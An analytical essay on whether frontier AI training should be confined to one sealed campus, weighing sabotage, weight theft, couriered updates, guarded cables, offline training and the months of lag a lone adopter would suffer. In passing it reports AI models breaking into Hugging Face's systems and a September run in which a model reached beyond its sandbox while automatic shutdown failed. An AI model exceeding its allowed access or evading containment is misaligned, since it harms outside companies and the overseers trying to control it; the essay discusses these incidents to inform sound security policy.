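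Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers are weak evidence for either side of this debate. They showed that a state will attack data centers openly, but Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from training a model. It said it hit Amazon because the company supports the US military.

If the theory is right, a single remote campus is the kind of project it calls for. Rivals can watch it and know they could stop it if they had to, so they have less reason to act early. But the lab and its government would be accepting that their most important AI project could be destroyed at any time. A single campus would also be a tempting target in a crisis, since one attack could cripple the whole project. Nuclear planners had a similar worry about putting many warheads on one missile in a fixed silo.

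Security against theft could make sabotage more tempting. A rival that can copy the model can keep up without destroying anything. If the campus makes copying nearly impossible, sabotage may be the rival's only way to avoid falling behind.

Spreading training across several sites would make sabotage less rewarding, and so less tempting. It would also make the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent, because a rival could no longer be confident of stopping the project with a limited attack. The rival might prepare a larger attack, or strike before the sites were finished. A lab concerned only with its own survival would choose several sites, but a government that wants to reassure its rivals might prefer one, if they believed there were no others.

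### What the standards ask for

The US government has not yet published detailed guidance on protecting AI campuses from physical attack. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) sets out a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidelines many US companies follow. The draft covers the computing environment, meaning the chips, storage, networks and software. According to the draft, a complete plan must also cover the site perimeter, the buildings, the systems that manage power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, but it leaves these to a separate initiative. A lab could therefore follow the draft closely without making its campus any harder to destroy.

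In its review of existing standards, the Foundation for American Innovation finds that physical attacks, and attacks on the systems that control power and cooling, matter more when the attacker is a capable state. The standards it surveyed were not written with AI training in mind. It recommends that labs treat checkpoint storage as one of their most sensitive systems, agree on procedures for incidents such as the sabotage of a training run, and plan for long recoveries. It also notes that labs lose computing time with every hour of investigation and repair, which gives managers a reason to restart before they are sure the saboteur has gone.

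## Can several sites be made as secure as one?

Linked campuses can survive the loss of one site, but every link has to carry as much data as the model contains, and under data parallelism every campus holds a full copy of the weights. A lab could reduce that exposure by sending updates by courier on storage drives, or by building its campuses close enough together to guard the cables between them. It could also keep only the most sensitive work on a sealed campus, or seal only the runs it expects to produce dangerous models. No lab has publicly reported training a frontier model with couriers or guarded cables, but labs already use parts of the other two approaches.

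### Exchanging updates by courier

The draft SL5 standard speculates that sites could carry updates on encrypted storage devices instead of sending them over a network link. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of several sites that share reinforcement learning work and exchange gradients this way once a day.

Carrying the data would be easy. The 72-trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's design takes up 144 terabytes, which fits on five 30-terabyte drives. If the lab spread it over 50 drives that each write 5 gigabytes per second, copying would take about ten minutes, and a plane could carry the drives from Atlanta to Wisconsin in a couple of hours.

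But training needs far more frequent exchanges. Epoch AI's run synchronizes about 1.8 million times in 100 days, while a daily courier would allow only 100 exchanges. Each site would have to train alone for about 18,000 steps between deliveries. The longest interval that Charles and colleagues tried in their DiLoCo tests was 300 steps, and their models were far smaller. Nobody knows whether copies trained separately for 18,000 steps would still average into one good model.

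Ordinary data parallelism would not work at this pace. If the sites updated the weights only when the drives arrived, the run would have 100 updates, each computed from 20 trillion tokens. That is about 18,000 times the batch size beyond which Epoch AI expects more text per update to help little.

Carrying the drives between sites would also delay each update. If a trip takes eight hours from door to door and the sites keep training, each update is 6,000 steps old when it arrives. If the chips wait for each update instead, they are idle for a third of each day.

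Reinforcement learning suits couriers better because each step can take much longer. The model must finish its tasks before it can learn from them, and a coding task may take many minutes. At five minutes per step, a site would complete 288 steps a day, just inside the range that Charles and colleagues tested. But they tested pretraining, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

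A lab could also do all the weight updates on one campus and use the others only to generate attempts. Couriers would bring the other campuses fresh weights once a day, and the attempts would go back as text, which is small enough to fit under the cap. The draft bans direct network connections between enclaves, so the text would presumably have to pass through the outer zone of the isolated network. Attempts made with day-old weights would teach the model less, because they show the mistakes of an earlier version.

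Any of these schemes would partly defeat the purpose of the cap. A cap of 37 megabits per second lets out about 0.4 terabytes a day, and the couriers would carry 360 times as much past it. Guards can count the drives, but an encrypted update looks like encrypted weights, so the lab has to trust the machines and people that fill the drives. The two people who approve sensitive operations on the weights might stop checking carefully if they had to sign off the same kind of shipment every day for months.

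Each trip is also another chance to lose the drives. Two sites that each sent one shipment a day would send 200 during a 100-day run. With five sites, if four sent their changes to the fifth each day and got the average back, there would be 800. If one shipment in 10,000 went missing, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of losing at least one would be about 2 percent with two sites and 8 percent with five.

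A thief who stole a shipment of drives would not necessarily get the model. If the drives held only the day's encrypted changes to the weights, the thief would also need the keys and the starting weights. The lab could scramble the data with random numbers and send the scrambled data and the numbers by separate routes, so that neither was useful alone. But it would still have to decide how to respond to each late shipment, and it might not learn for days whether someone had copied the drives.

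Drives also bring data into an enclave, and a corrupted update would go straight into the model. A digital signature can show that nobody altered the data on the way, but not that the machines at the other campus were uncompromised when they wrote it.

Couriers keep the cap's best feature, since an intruder who controls machines inside the enclave still cannot send the model out quickly over a network. Someone has to carry it, and people carrying drives are easier to watch than a line that moves 6 petabits per second.

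The nearest precedent is from May 2025, when OpenAI sent the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos only wanted to run the finished model, so the weights traveled once, in one direction, whereas a training run shared between sites would need drives going both ways every day.

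### Neighboring campuses with guarded cables

Campuses a few kilometers apart could exchange gradients at every step over cables that guards can reach. The draft's rule on protected cabling already provides for this between buildings.

Thiergart and colleagues say that each enclave must be in "a single physical facility", but the draft does not define a facility, so it is unclear whether neighboring campuses could share an enclave. If two fenced properties joined by an alarmed trench count as one facility, they can form one enclave, and the cap does not apply to the cable between them. If they count as two, the ban on network connections between enclaves rules out the cable, however well the lab guards it.

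The draft gives guards 5 minutes to respond when sensitive material is lying open and 15 when it is locked away. These limits apply to rooms, but they give a rough idea of how long such a cable could be. A guard driving at 60 kilometers per hour covers 5 kilometers in 5 minutes, so with guards at both ends, a cable could be 10 kilometers long under the stricter limit and 30 kilometers under the looser one.

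Google's campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, which Patel and colleagues described in 2024, are close to this range. Three are about 24 kilometers apart, so guards could travel between them in 15 minutes. The fourth is about 80 kilometers away and would need guard posts along the route. Google has not described any such protection for its cables.

A lab could in principle guard a much longer line. A post every 10 kilometers between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses would mean about 110 posts. Keeping two guards on duty at each would take more than 900 people, who might cost $140 million a year at $150,000 each, a small sum next to the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of AI data center. It would be harder to get control of a strip of land more than 1,100 kilometers long and respond to every false alarm on it. Guards along the line also could not protect the machines at either end.

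Short cables also need less extra equipment. A link between facilities as fast as Epoch AI's would need many thousands of encryptors. Within an enclave, the standard requires chips to check each other's identity and encrypt what they exchange. If neighboring buildings were one enclave, chips that met this standard could do most of what the encryptors do, but current chips do not fully meet it.

The extra power is less certain. Three neighboring campuses of 2 GW each could complete a run of about 29 units in 100 days, even with 2025 chips. That is more than Nesov's forecast for 2028, and with 2031 chips the same campuses would roughly match his forecast for 2031. But 6 GW is about the capacity of one of the largest transmission corridors in the United States, so the campuses would need nearly all of such a corridor, a second corridor, or their own generators.

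Splitting the load among neighboring campuses would ease some of the limits on a single campus. Each could have its own land and substation, and a hostile city council could block only one. But neighbors usually apply to the same grid operator and compete for power from the same plants. They would lose the advantage Andersson Lipcsey and Negele saw for Europe, where linked sites could apply in different countries at once. If the region ran short of power on a hot afternoon, all three campuses might have to cut back together.

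The arrangement protects against theft almost as well as one campus does, though each property adds gates, local contractors and cleared staff. It protects much less well against attack. A single fire would not destroy buildings 10 kilometers apart, but one attacker could reach them all, much as Iranian drones disabled two of Amazon's zones in the UAE.

### Dividing the work between sites

A lab can also keep pretraining on one campus and move other work elsewhere. If experiments and running finished models take up half the campus, moving them could double the size of the lab's largest training run without adding power to the campus.

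What can move depends mainly on whether the task needs the frontier model's weights. The table follows the draft's rules where it has them.

| Task | Needs the frontier weights? | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes, and changes them every few seconds | One enclave |
| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | Yes | One enclave, or several with couriers, which is untested |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Yes, but slightly old weights may do | A second enclave |
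| Executing the code that the model writes | No | The outer zone, on any site |
| Running a finished model | Yes, but never changes them | A second enclave |
| Studying the model's inner workings | Yes | Any enclave with a copy |
| Collecting and screening training data | No | Separate staging areas |
| Experiments on smaller models | No | The outer zone, on any site |

Data preparation is the easiest to move. The draft requires labs to hold outside data in areas physically separate from their internal systems until automated screening has cleared it, and people review whatever the screening flags. At 4 bytes per token, the 2,000 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's run take up about 8,000 terabytes. A one-way connection of 7.4 gigabits per second could deliver them in 100 days, and the cap would not apply because it limits only outgoing data. Synthetic data is an exception if the frontier model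 generates it, because the site would then need the model's weights.

Reinforcement learning has to take place partly outside the enclave. Only tested and signed code may run inside, so a model that is learning to program would presumably have to run its programs in the outer zone, sending the code out under the bandwidth cap and getting the results back. At 37 megabits per second, about 10 trillion tokens could leave in 100 days. That seems like more than enough if the model's reasoning stays inside, but a lab running a huge number of tasks in parallel might reach the limit.

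Experiments on smaller models don't expose the frontier weights, but researchers use them to work out the methods for the next model, so it is hard to decide where to run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some of the measures for protecting such ideas from highly capable states might need government support and years of preparation. Their framework leaves each lab to decide which ideas justify those measures. A lab that moved all its experiments to an ordinary cloud provider would free a lot of power, but it might expose its methods even if it kept the frontier weights secure.

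Running finished models is the best-developed case. The secure inference data center that RAND described in August 2026 uses one-way data diodes, keeps the parts of the system strictly separate, and relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component does what its specification says. The design addresses both theft of the model and tampering with it.

Because the restrictions on such sites limit their general use, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It advises starting detailed design and prototyping, so the design is still unproven in practice.

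Los Alamos has a partial version of this arrangement. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on a classified network on its Venado supercomputer, as a shared resource for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Vox, the users include scientists at Livermore, more than 1,000 kilometers away. The weights stay at Los Alamos while questions and answers travel between the sites, much as the draft lets a distant office work with an enclave.

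Venado is tiny by the standards of frontier training. It has 3,480 NVIDIA chips, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million. A number of scientific projects also lost access when Los Alamos moved the machine to the secure network, which is a big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

Separate inference sites can also weaken the case for a sealed training campus. Once a lab sells access to a model, it usually runs copies in commercial data centers, where a thief can steal the model instead. The sealed campus then protects the model only until its release, unless the lab also seals every site that runs it.

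This matters less for a lab that uses its best model only internally. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as labs approach automated AI research, their models' value will increasingly come from internal research rather than from customers. Thousands of copies of the model might then work as researchers inside an enclave, using power that could otherwise go to training. The lab could build a second enclave for them at another site and send each new version there by courier. That would put a complete copy of the weights at a second site, but it would need a few deliveries a year instead of one every day.

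### Sealing only the runs that cross a threshold

A lab could save the sealed campus for its most dangerous models and link sites for everything else. The draft takes roughly this approach. Its strictest rules protect "covered models", which pass a capability threshold that each lab sets for itself, and lower-risk models can run outside the weight enclaves. OpenAI similarly adapts its safeguards in general to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk.

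A lab has to choose where to train a model before it knows what the model will be able to do. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). If OpenAI had trained Astra on linked sites and planned to seal only models above the threshold, every site would by then have held a copy of the weights.

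Even if a lab could implement SL5 in the six months the task force is aiming for, a 100-day training run that started on the day of the decision would end before the protections were ready.

A lab knows in advance how much computing a run will use, so it could seal every run above a set size, but it would have to keep lowering that limit as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a model that takes 5 units today would take about 0.6 units in two years, slightly more than Grok 4 took. Even with a lower limit, a new technique could produce an unexpectedly capable model in a run below it.

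Testing the model during the run would give an earlier warning. The lab could train on linked sites, test each checkpoint, and move the run to the sealed campus when the results became worrying. The weights would be easy to move, but the lab would also need a large sealed campus with free chips at that moment. It would have to either keep tens of billions of dollars of equipment idle or interrupt other work there. It could delete the copies at the other sites but couldn't be sure that nobody had already taken one.

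A lab that seals a harmless run loses some time and computing power, but a lab that fails to seal a dangerous one may lose the model for good. A careful lab would therefore set its threshold for sealing well below the level it considers dangerous, and almost every new flagship model at the frontier would exceed it. Those runs are also the most likely to outgrow one campus, so the exemption would mostly cover smaller models that have little need for linked sites.

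### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI has avoided the problem of prediction by applying one rule on internet access to all its frontier training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, explains how the company strengthened the containment of these runs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models practice searching and browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages rather than on the live internet. OpenAI says that neither training nor most evaluation needs live access.

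ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning resumed on October 1, after the September pause. OpenAI has since set aside substantial computing power for teams of its own AI agents to keep testing the barriers, and it uses the results to decide whether training can go ahead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

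The main purpose of isolating a training cluster is to keep the model from reaching outside systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies heavily on isolation during training because it cannot yet count on its models to behave as their developers intend. It describes network barriers that cut "the entire cluster off from the internet". OpenAI has published no commitment to keep that cluster on one campus, and the same barriers could surround several campuses joined by private lines.

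Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating AI data centers from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, InfoCom reports. The draft SL5 standard could avoid this because its isolated network can extend to a secured office in San Francisco. InfoCom also cites an OpenAI security engineer on another difficulty. Thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many kinds of tools and resources, so the barrier has to let a lot of legitimate work through.

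Offline training does not close every channel. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments.

The September incident also shows why an outbound cap would be useful even on an isolated network. OpenAI's monitors detected the model's behavior in less than 15 minutes, according to Diario TI, but the automatic shutdown failed, and a person stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The model was looking for an answer to a task, not trying to send out its weights. If it had been, a cap of 37 megabits per second would have let out at most 42 gigabytes in two and a half hours, or 0.03 percent of a 144-terabyte model.

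## What does the limit cost a lab that accepts it alone?

A lab that confines its frontier runs to one campus gives up little computing power while those runs still fit there, perhaps until about 2028. After that, rivals can use more computing power by linking campuses, which would add little expense or delay if Epoch AI's estimates hold. Epoch AI concludes that AI companies will probably keep scaling up even if no utility offers them several gigawatts in one place, so the lab can't count on a power shortage to slow its rivals.

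### How many months behind?

A gap in computing power can be expressed as the time since rivals were training at the size the confined lab is limited to. If rivals use *R* times as much computing, and the computing in frontier runs grows *g*-fold a year, the lab is ln *R* ÷ ln *g* years behind. Epoch AI estimates that this computing grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gap puts the lab ln 4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months, behind. A twofold gap puts it about 5 months behind, and a tenfold gap about 17 months.

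If training runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow closer to threefold a year. A fourfold gap in compute would then take longer to open, but it would leave the lab 15 months behind.

If the campus never changes, the lab falls another 12 months behind every year, because its training runs stay the size its rivals' runs were when they passed it. If newer chips give the lab 40 percent more computing from the same electricity each year, it falls behind by about 9.5 months a year instead. But the lab has to buy those chips, and at Epoch AI's prices the racks for one gigawatt cost about $15 billion.

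Better training methods also let a lab get more out of the same chips. If they keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the gain is 2.8-fold a year. If the confined lab knows the same methods as its rivals, a fourfold gap in computing puts it only about six months behind. Six months ago, the rivals' runs were a little under half their present size, and their methods needed about 1.7 times as much computing. So the rivals then had roughly a quarter of their present effective computing, about what the confined lab has now.

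| What happens to the campus | Extra lag each year, counting computing power only | Extra lag each year, counting better methods too |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 12 months | 7 months |
| The lab keeps replacing its chips but gets no more power | 9.5 months | 6 months |
| The campus grows as fast as the largest single sites have | 3 months | 2 months |

A lab that wants to match its rivals' current model has to wait longer. It has to get four times as much out of its campus, which takes 16 months with better methods alone and about 12 if it also replaces its chips every year, and its rivals will have a better model by then.

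Training for longer doesn't help much. The lab could match a run four times the size by training for 400 days instead of 100, but it would finish 300 days later, which is almost exactly the ten months it was trying to save.

A lab whose campus could complete a training run of 19 × 10²⁷ operations in early 2028 would roughly match both Epoch AI's projection for Meta's Hyperion and the largest runs Nesov expects that year. If the lab kept replacing its chips but got no more electrical power, it could complete a run of about 52 × 10²⁷ operations by 2031. Nesov expects the leading runs to reach 220 × 10²⁷ by then. His forecast implies that the leading runs grow only about 2.2-fold a year, so the fourfold gap would put the lab 22 months behind if only computing power counts, and about 9 months behind if better methods count too.

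All three inputs are uncertain. The fivefold growth describes the years since 2020, and Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 is only about a third of what that trend would predict. The 40 percent gain from chips is probably the most reliable, although a lab benefits only if it can keep the campus running while it swaps them. The figure for better methods is the least certain. If the halving took a year instead of eight months, the lag from a fourfold gap would grow only from 6 months to 7, but the calculation also assumes that every lab knows the same methods, and labs keep their best ones secret. Across these assumptions, a fourfold gap puts a lab 6 to 22 months behind.

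The confined lab saves the money its rivals spend on more campuses for the same run, and it can still build at other sites for experiments and other work that doesn't touch the weights. More experiments might lead to better methods sooner and reduce the lag.

### Costs that start on the first day

Isolation burdens a lab in other ways from the start, even while its campus is big enough for every run. The most visible burden is having to move research teams into data centers in Iowa or elsewhere. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised this with *Fortune* in October 2026, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. InfoCom's account of the same interview adds that he questioned whether the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that made the change alone.

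Adler takes safety measures seriously. He now runs Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that works on AI safety benchmarks and standards. In September he wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, if reports about the design of its newest model were true (Fortune, 2026).

His objection is strongest against an air gap with no remote offices. The draft SL5 standard would let researchers stay in San Francisco, but Thiergart and colleagues want people to use the isolated network only from inside secure zones, and want anyone entering those zones unescorted to hold the highest of five internal clearances. A researcher could not check on an experiment from home. A lab that cleared 2,000 researchers and rescreened them every 13 months would have to rescreen about 150 a month. The draft also places stricter obligations on people with more access, including restrictions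 on what they do after they leave. Such rules hurt a lab most when it is the only one that has them, because researchers who dislike them can take jobs with a rival.

OpenAI found a cheaper compromise that avoids the move to Iowa. Clubic reports that OpenAI's researchers still run experiments remotely, while the models can access only an offline copy of the web. However, an intruder who takes over a researcher's account may still have a way in.

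Research would also slow down. Because a weight enclave runs only tested and signed code, a researcher who finds a bug in a training run can't fix it on the spot. If the lab writes off a $50 billion campus over five years, each hour costs more than $1 million, and a run that stands idle for eight hours while a fix is tested and approved wastes about $9 million. Much of the delay would hold up people instead of machines. If isolation slowed a lab's work on new methods by an illustrative one fifth, and the lab could not borrow its rivals' methods, its lag would grow by about one more month each year.

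An isolated lab also needs internal copies of the software libraries, documentation and AI coding assistants that other labs reach over the internet, and someone has to screen every update before it comes in. The coding assistants would also need their own chips. OpenAI kept outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, which suggests that an isolated lab would have to rebuild many ordinary services.

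Isolation also makes tests less realistic. *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet ?*, an article on the French site Developpez that draws on reporting by The Verge, explains that testing an AI agent in a sealed environment cannot show how it would behave among live servers, real login systems and other agents. OpenAI holds that neither training nor most testing needs the live internet, so this loss is modest for now. It would grow if labs trained models to do longer jobs on live systems, which are harder to imitate than stored web pages.

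### What a lone adopter gets in return

A thief who can't get into one lab can try another. If five labs had models of about the same quality, and a state had a 20 percent chance of stealing each one within a year, it would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one. If one of the labs made theft impossible, the chance would fall only to 59 percent. It could fall even less, because the state could move the people it had assigned to that lab to the other four.

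The benefit is larger for a lab that is ahead. If its model is six months ahead of any rival's, a perfect perimeter forces a thief to settle for a model that is six months behind. But a confined lab that keeps its chips up to date and gets no more power loses about six months each year after it reaches its power ceiling. Its lead would be gone in about a year, and a thief could then get an equally good model elsewhere.

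Defenders of strict security can reply that a leading lab has more to lose than the comparison suggests. A copied model also reveals some of the methods behind it, which rivals might lack. A lab with a lead can also tolerate the delay. If it is ten months ahead, it could train with a quarter of its rivals' computing power and still be level with them, as long as its lead came from better methods or earlier work.

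One lab's security also matters to its customers, whatever the other labs do. Someone who steals a model can study it privately for weaknesses and then use them against the companies that rely on it. Governments have an even stronger interest in that security. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3 for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and if an attacker had tampered with o3, the safety of another company's model would not help. Securing one lab therefore helps protect its model from sabotage, even though a spy could often steal another lab's model instead.

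These are good reasons for a lab to protect itself well even if its rivals don't. They are weaker reasons to confine training to a single campus, because much of what customers and governments want comes from screening staff, checking code and limiting access, which a lab can also do at several sites, though it costs more. A lab that accepts the limit alone loses months and mainly gains the outbound cap on its weights. That protection is worth less if a state can steal a similar model elsewhere.

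### What labs have accepted on their own

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A limit on where a lab trains is different from a pause, but both delay the lab while its rivals continue. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would presumably accept the limit alone only while it had a significant lead.

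OpenAI has accepted short delays on its own. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI paused frontier training again from September 20 to October 1, according to the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. The two pauses add up to 25 days, not counting the runs that stayed on hold. A confined lab that kept its chips up to date would lose 25 days every seven or eight weeks, indefinitely. OpenAI paused because its models had already got out and harmed other companies, whereas a lab usually sees no such damage before a theft.

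The SL5 Task Force has planned around this reluctance. Its six-month target for switching on SL5 lets each lab wait until it decides it needs that protection. Thiergart and colleagues write that their work must account for competitive pressure and the need to keep innovating quickly. Their first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years, such as buildings, hardware and the staff to run a security program. A lab could pay for those early and put off the rules that slow its researchers down. The contributors acknowledged in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though according to the draft, a mention does not imply endorsement.

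Keeping the option to confine training later is expensive. No one can build a gigawatt campus in six months, and even Colossus 2, one of the fastest projects so far, took more than a year to approach that size. A lab that had spread its chips over ten medium-sized sites would have nowhere large enough to move a frontier run. To keep the option open, a lab would have to build the largest campus it could get power for, link it to others for now, and be ready to cut the links. Microsoft's plans already look something like this, although it has not announced a plan to seal a campus.

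Some practitioners doubt that even disconnection is practical. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that nearly every one of their posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug the models, InfoCom reports. The engineer thought this showed how poorly the public understands the conditions in which labs train and test models. OpenAI's move to offline training shows that a large lab will accept part of what those comments asked for. The move hasn't tested Adler's doubt, because OpenAI's researchers can still work from outside the data centers.

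### Ways to share the cost

Among the main proposals, only a common security standard deals with where a lab trains. The draft SL5 standard in practice confines pretraining to one campus. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls, so organizations already using the catalog need only adopt the additions. Labs that share a standard can share the work of deciding what to build. A shared standard could also make chip makers more willing to cooperate, because several labs asking for the same feature would have more influence than one. Chip makers need years to develop security features, and according to the draft, labs can't gain influence over a chip's design after the fact.

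A lab that follows a voluntary standard still loses time to labs that don't. Each lab also chooses its own threshold for which models to protect, so two labs could follow the same standard and confine very different training runs. A government could make the rules binding on every lab in its own country, at least for the runs it cared about, but it could not bind labs abroad. The months that domestic labs lost to foreign ones would then be a problem for the whole country.

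Governments could also pay for part of the work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers to screen their staff well enough. Such help would relieve a lab of one of the most awkward burdens of isolation, however many campuses it trains on.

Land and power are a more direct form of help. *The Soldier's Servant*, Cowan's newsletter essay arguing that AI data centers are military technology, traces US policy's move in this direction. President Biden opened federal land to frontier AI data centers in January 2025, with clean-power conditions. Six months later, President Trump replaced that order with one that dropped the climate conditions and also covered high-voltage lines and substations. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended in 2024 that AI projects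 receive the Defense Department's highest priority rating. Suppliers must fill contracts with that rating before other orders, which could shorten the wait for transformers.

Help of this kind could raise a campus's ceiling. If it doubled the power at one site, the confined lab would regain about 5 months, or 3 once better methods are counted. But rivals could get the same help, and the orders Cowan describes would be as useful to a lab with ten linked sites as to a lab with one. A government that wanted confinement could reserve its land and priority ratings for labs that accept it, to compensate them for the lost months.

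The third approach is for labs to agree to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the race, with independent monitoring and international regulation. Developpez reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) lists his three steps as outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which delays it the least, while coordination on pace needs rivals to agree.

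None of the three steps concerns where a lab trains. Developpez reports that some critics see the proposal as a way for the dominant companies to strengthen their position while appearing generous. It also describes the objection that the United States could lose its lead over China if it paused alone, just as a lab that accepted the limit alone could lose ground to its competitors.

An agreement to slow the growth of frontier training runs would reduce the burden of confinement more than extra power would. If the computing used in those runs grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, while the largest single sites kept growing about 3.3-fold, a lab with one of those sites might never reach the site's limit. A lack of computing power would then not delay it relative to rivals that train across linked sites, and its only burdens would be the clearances, duplicate tools and slower research.
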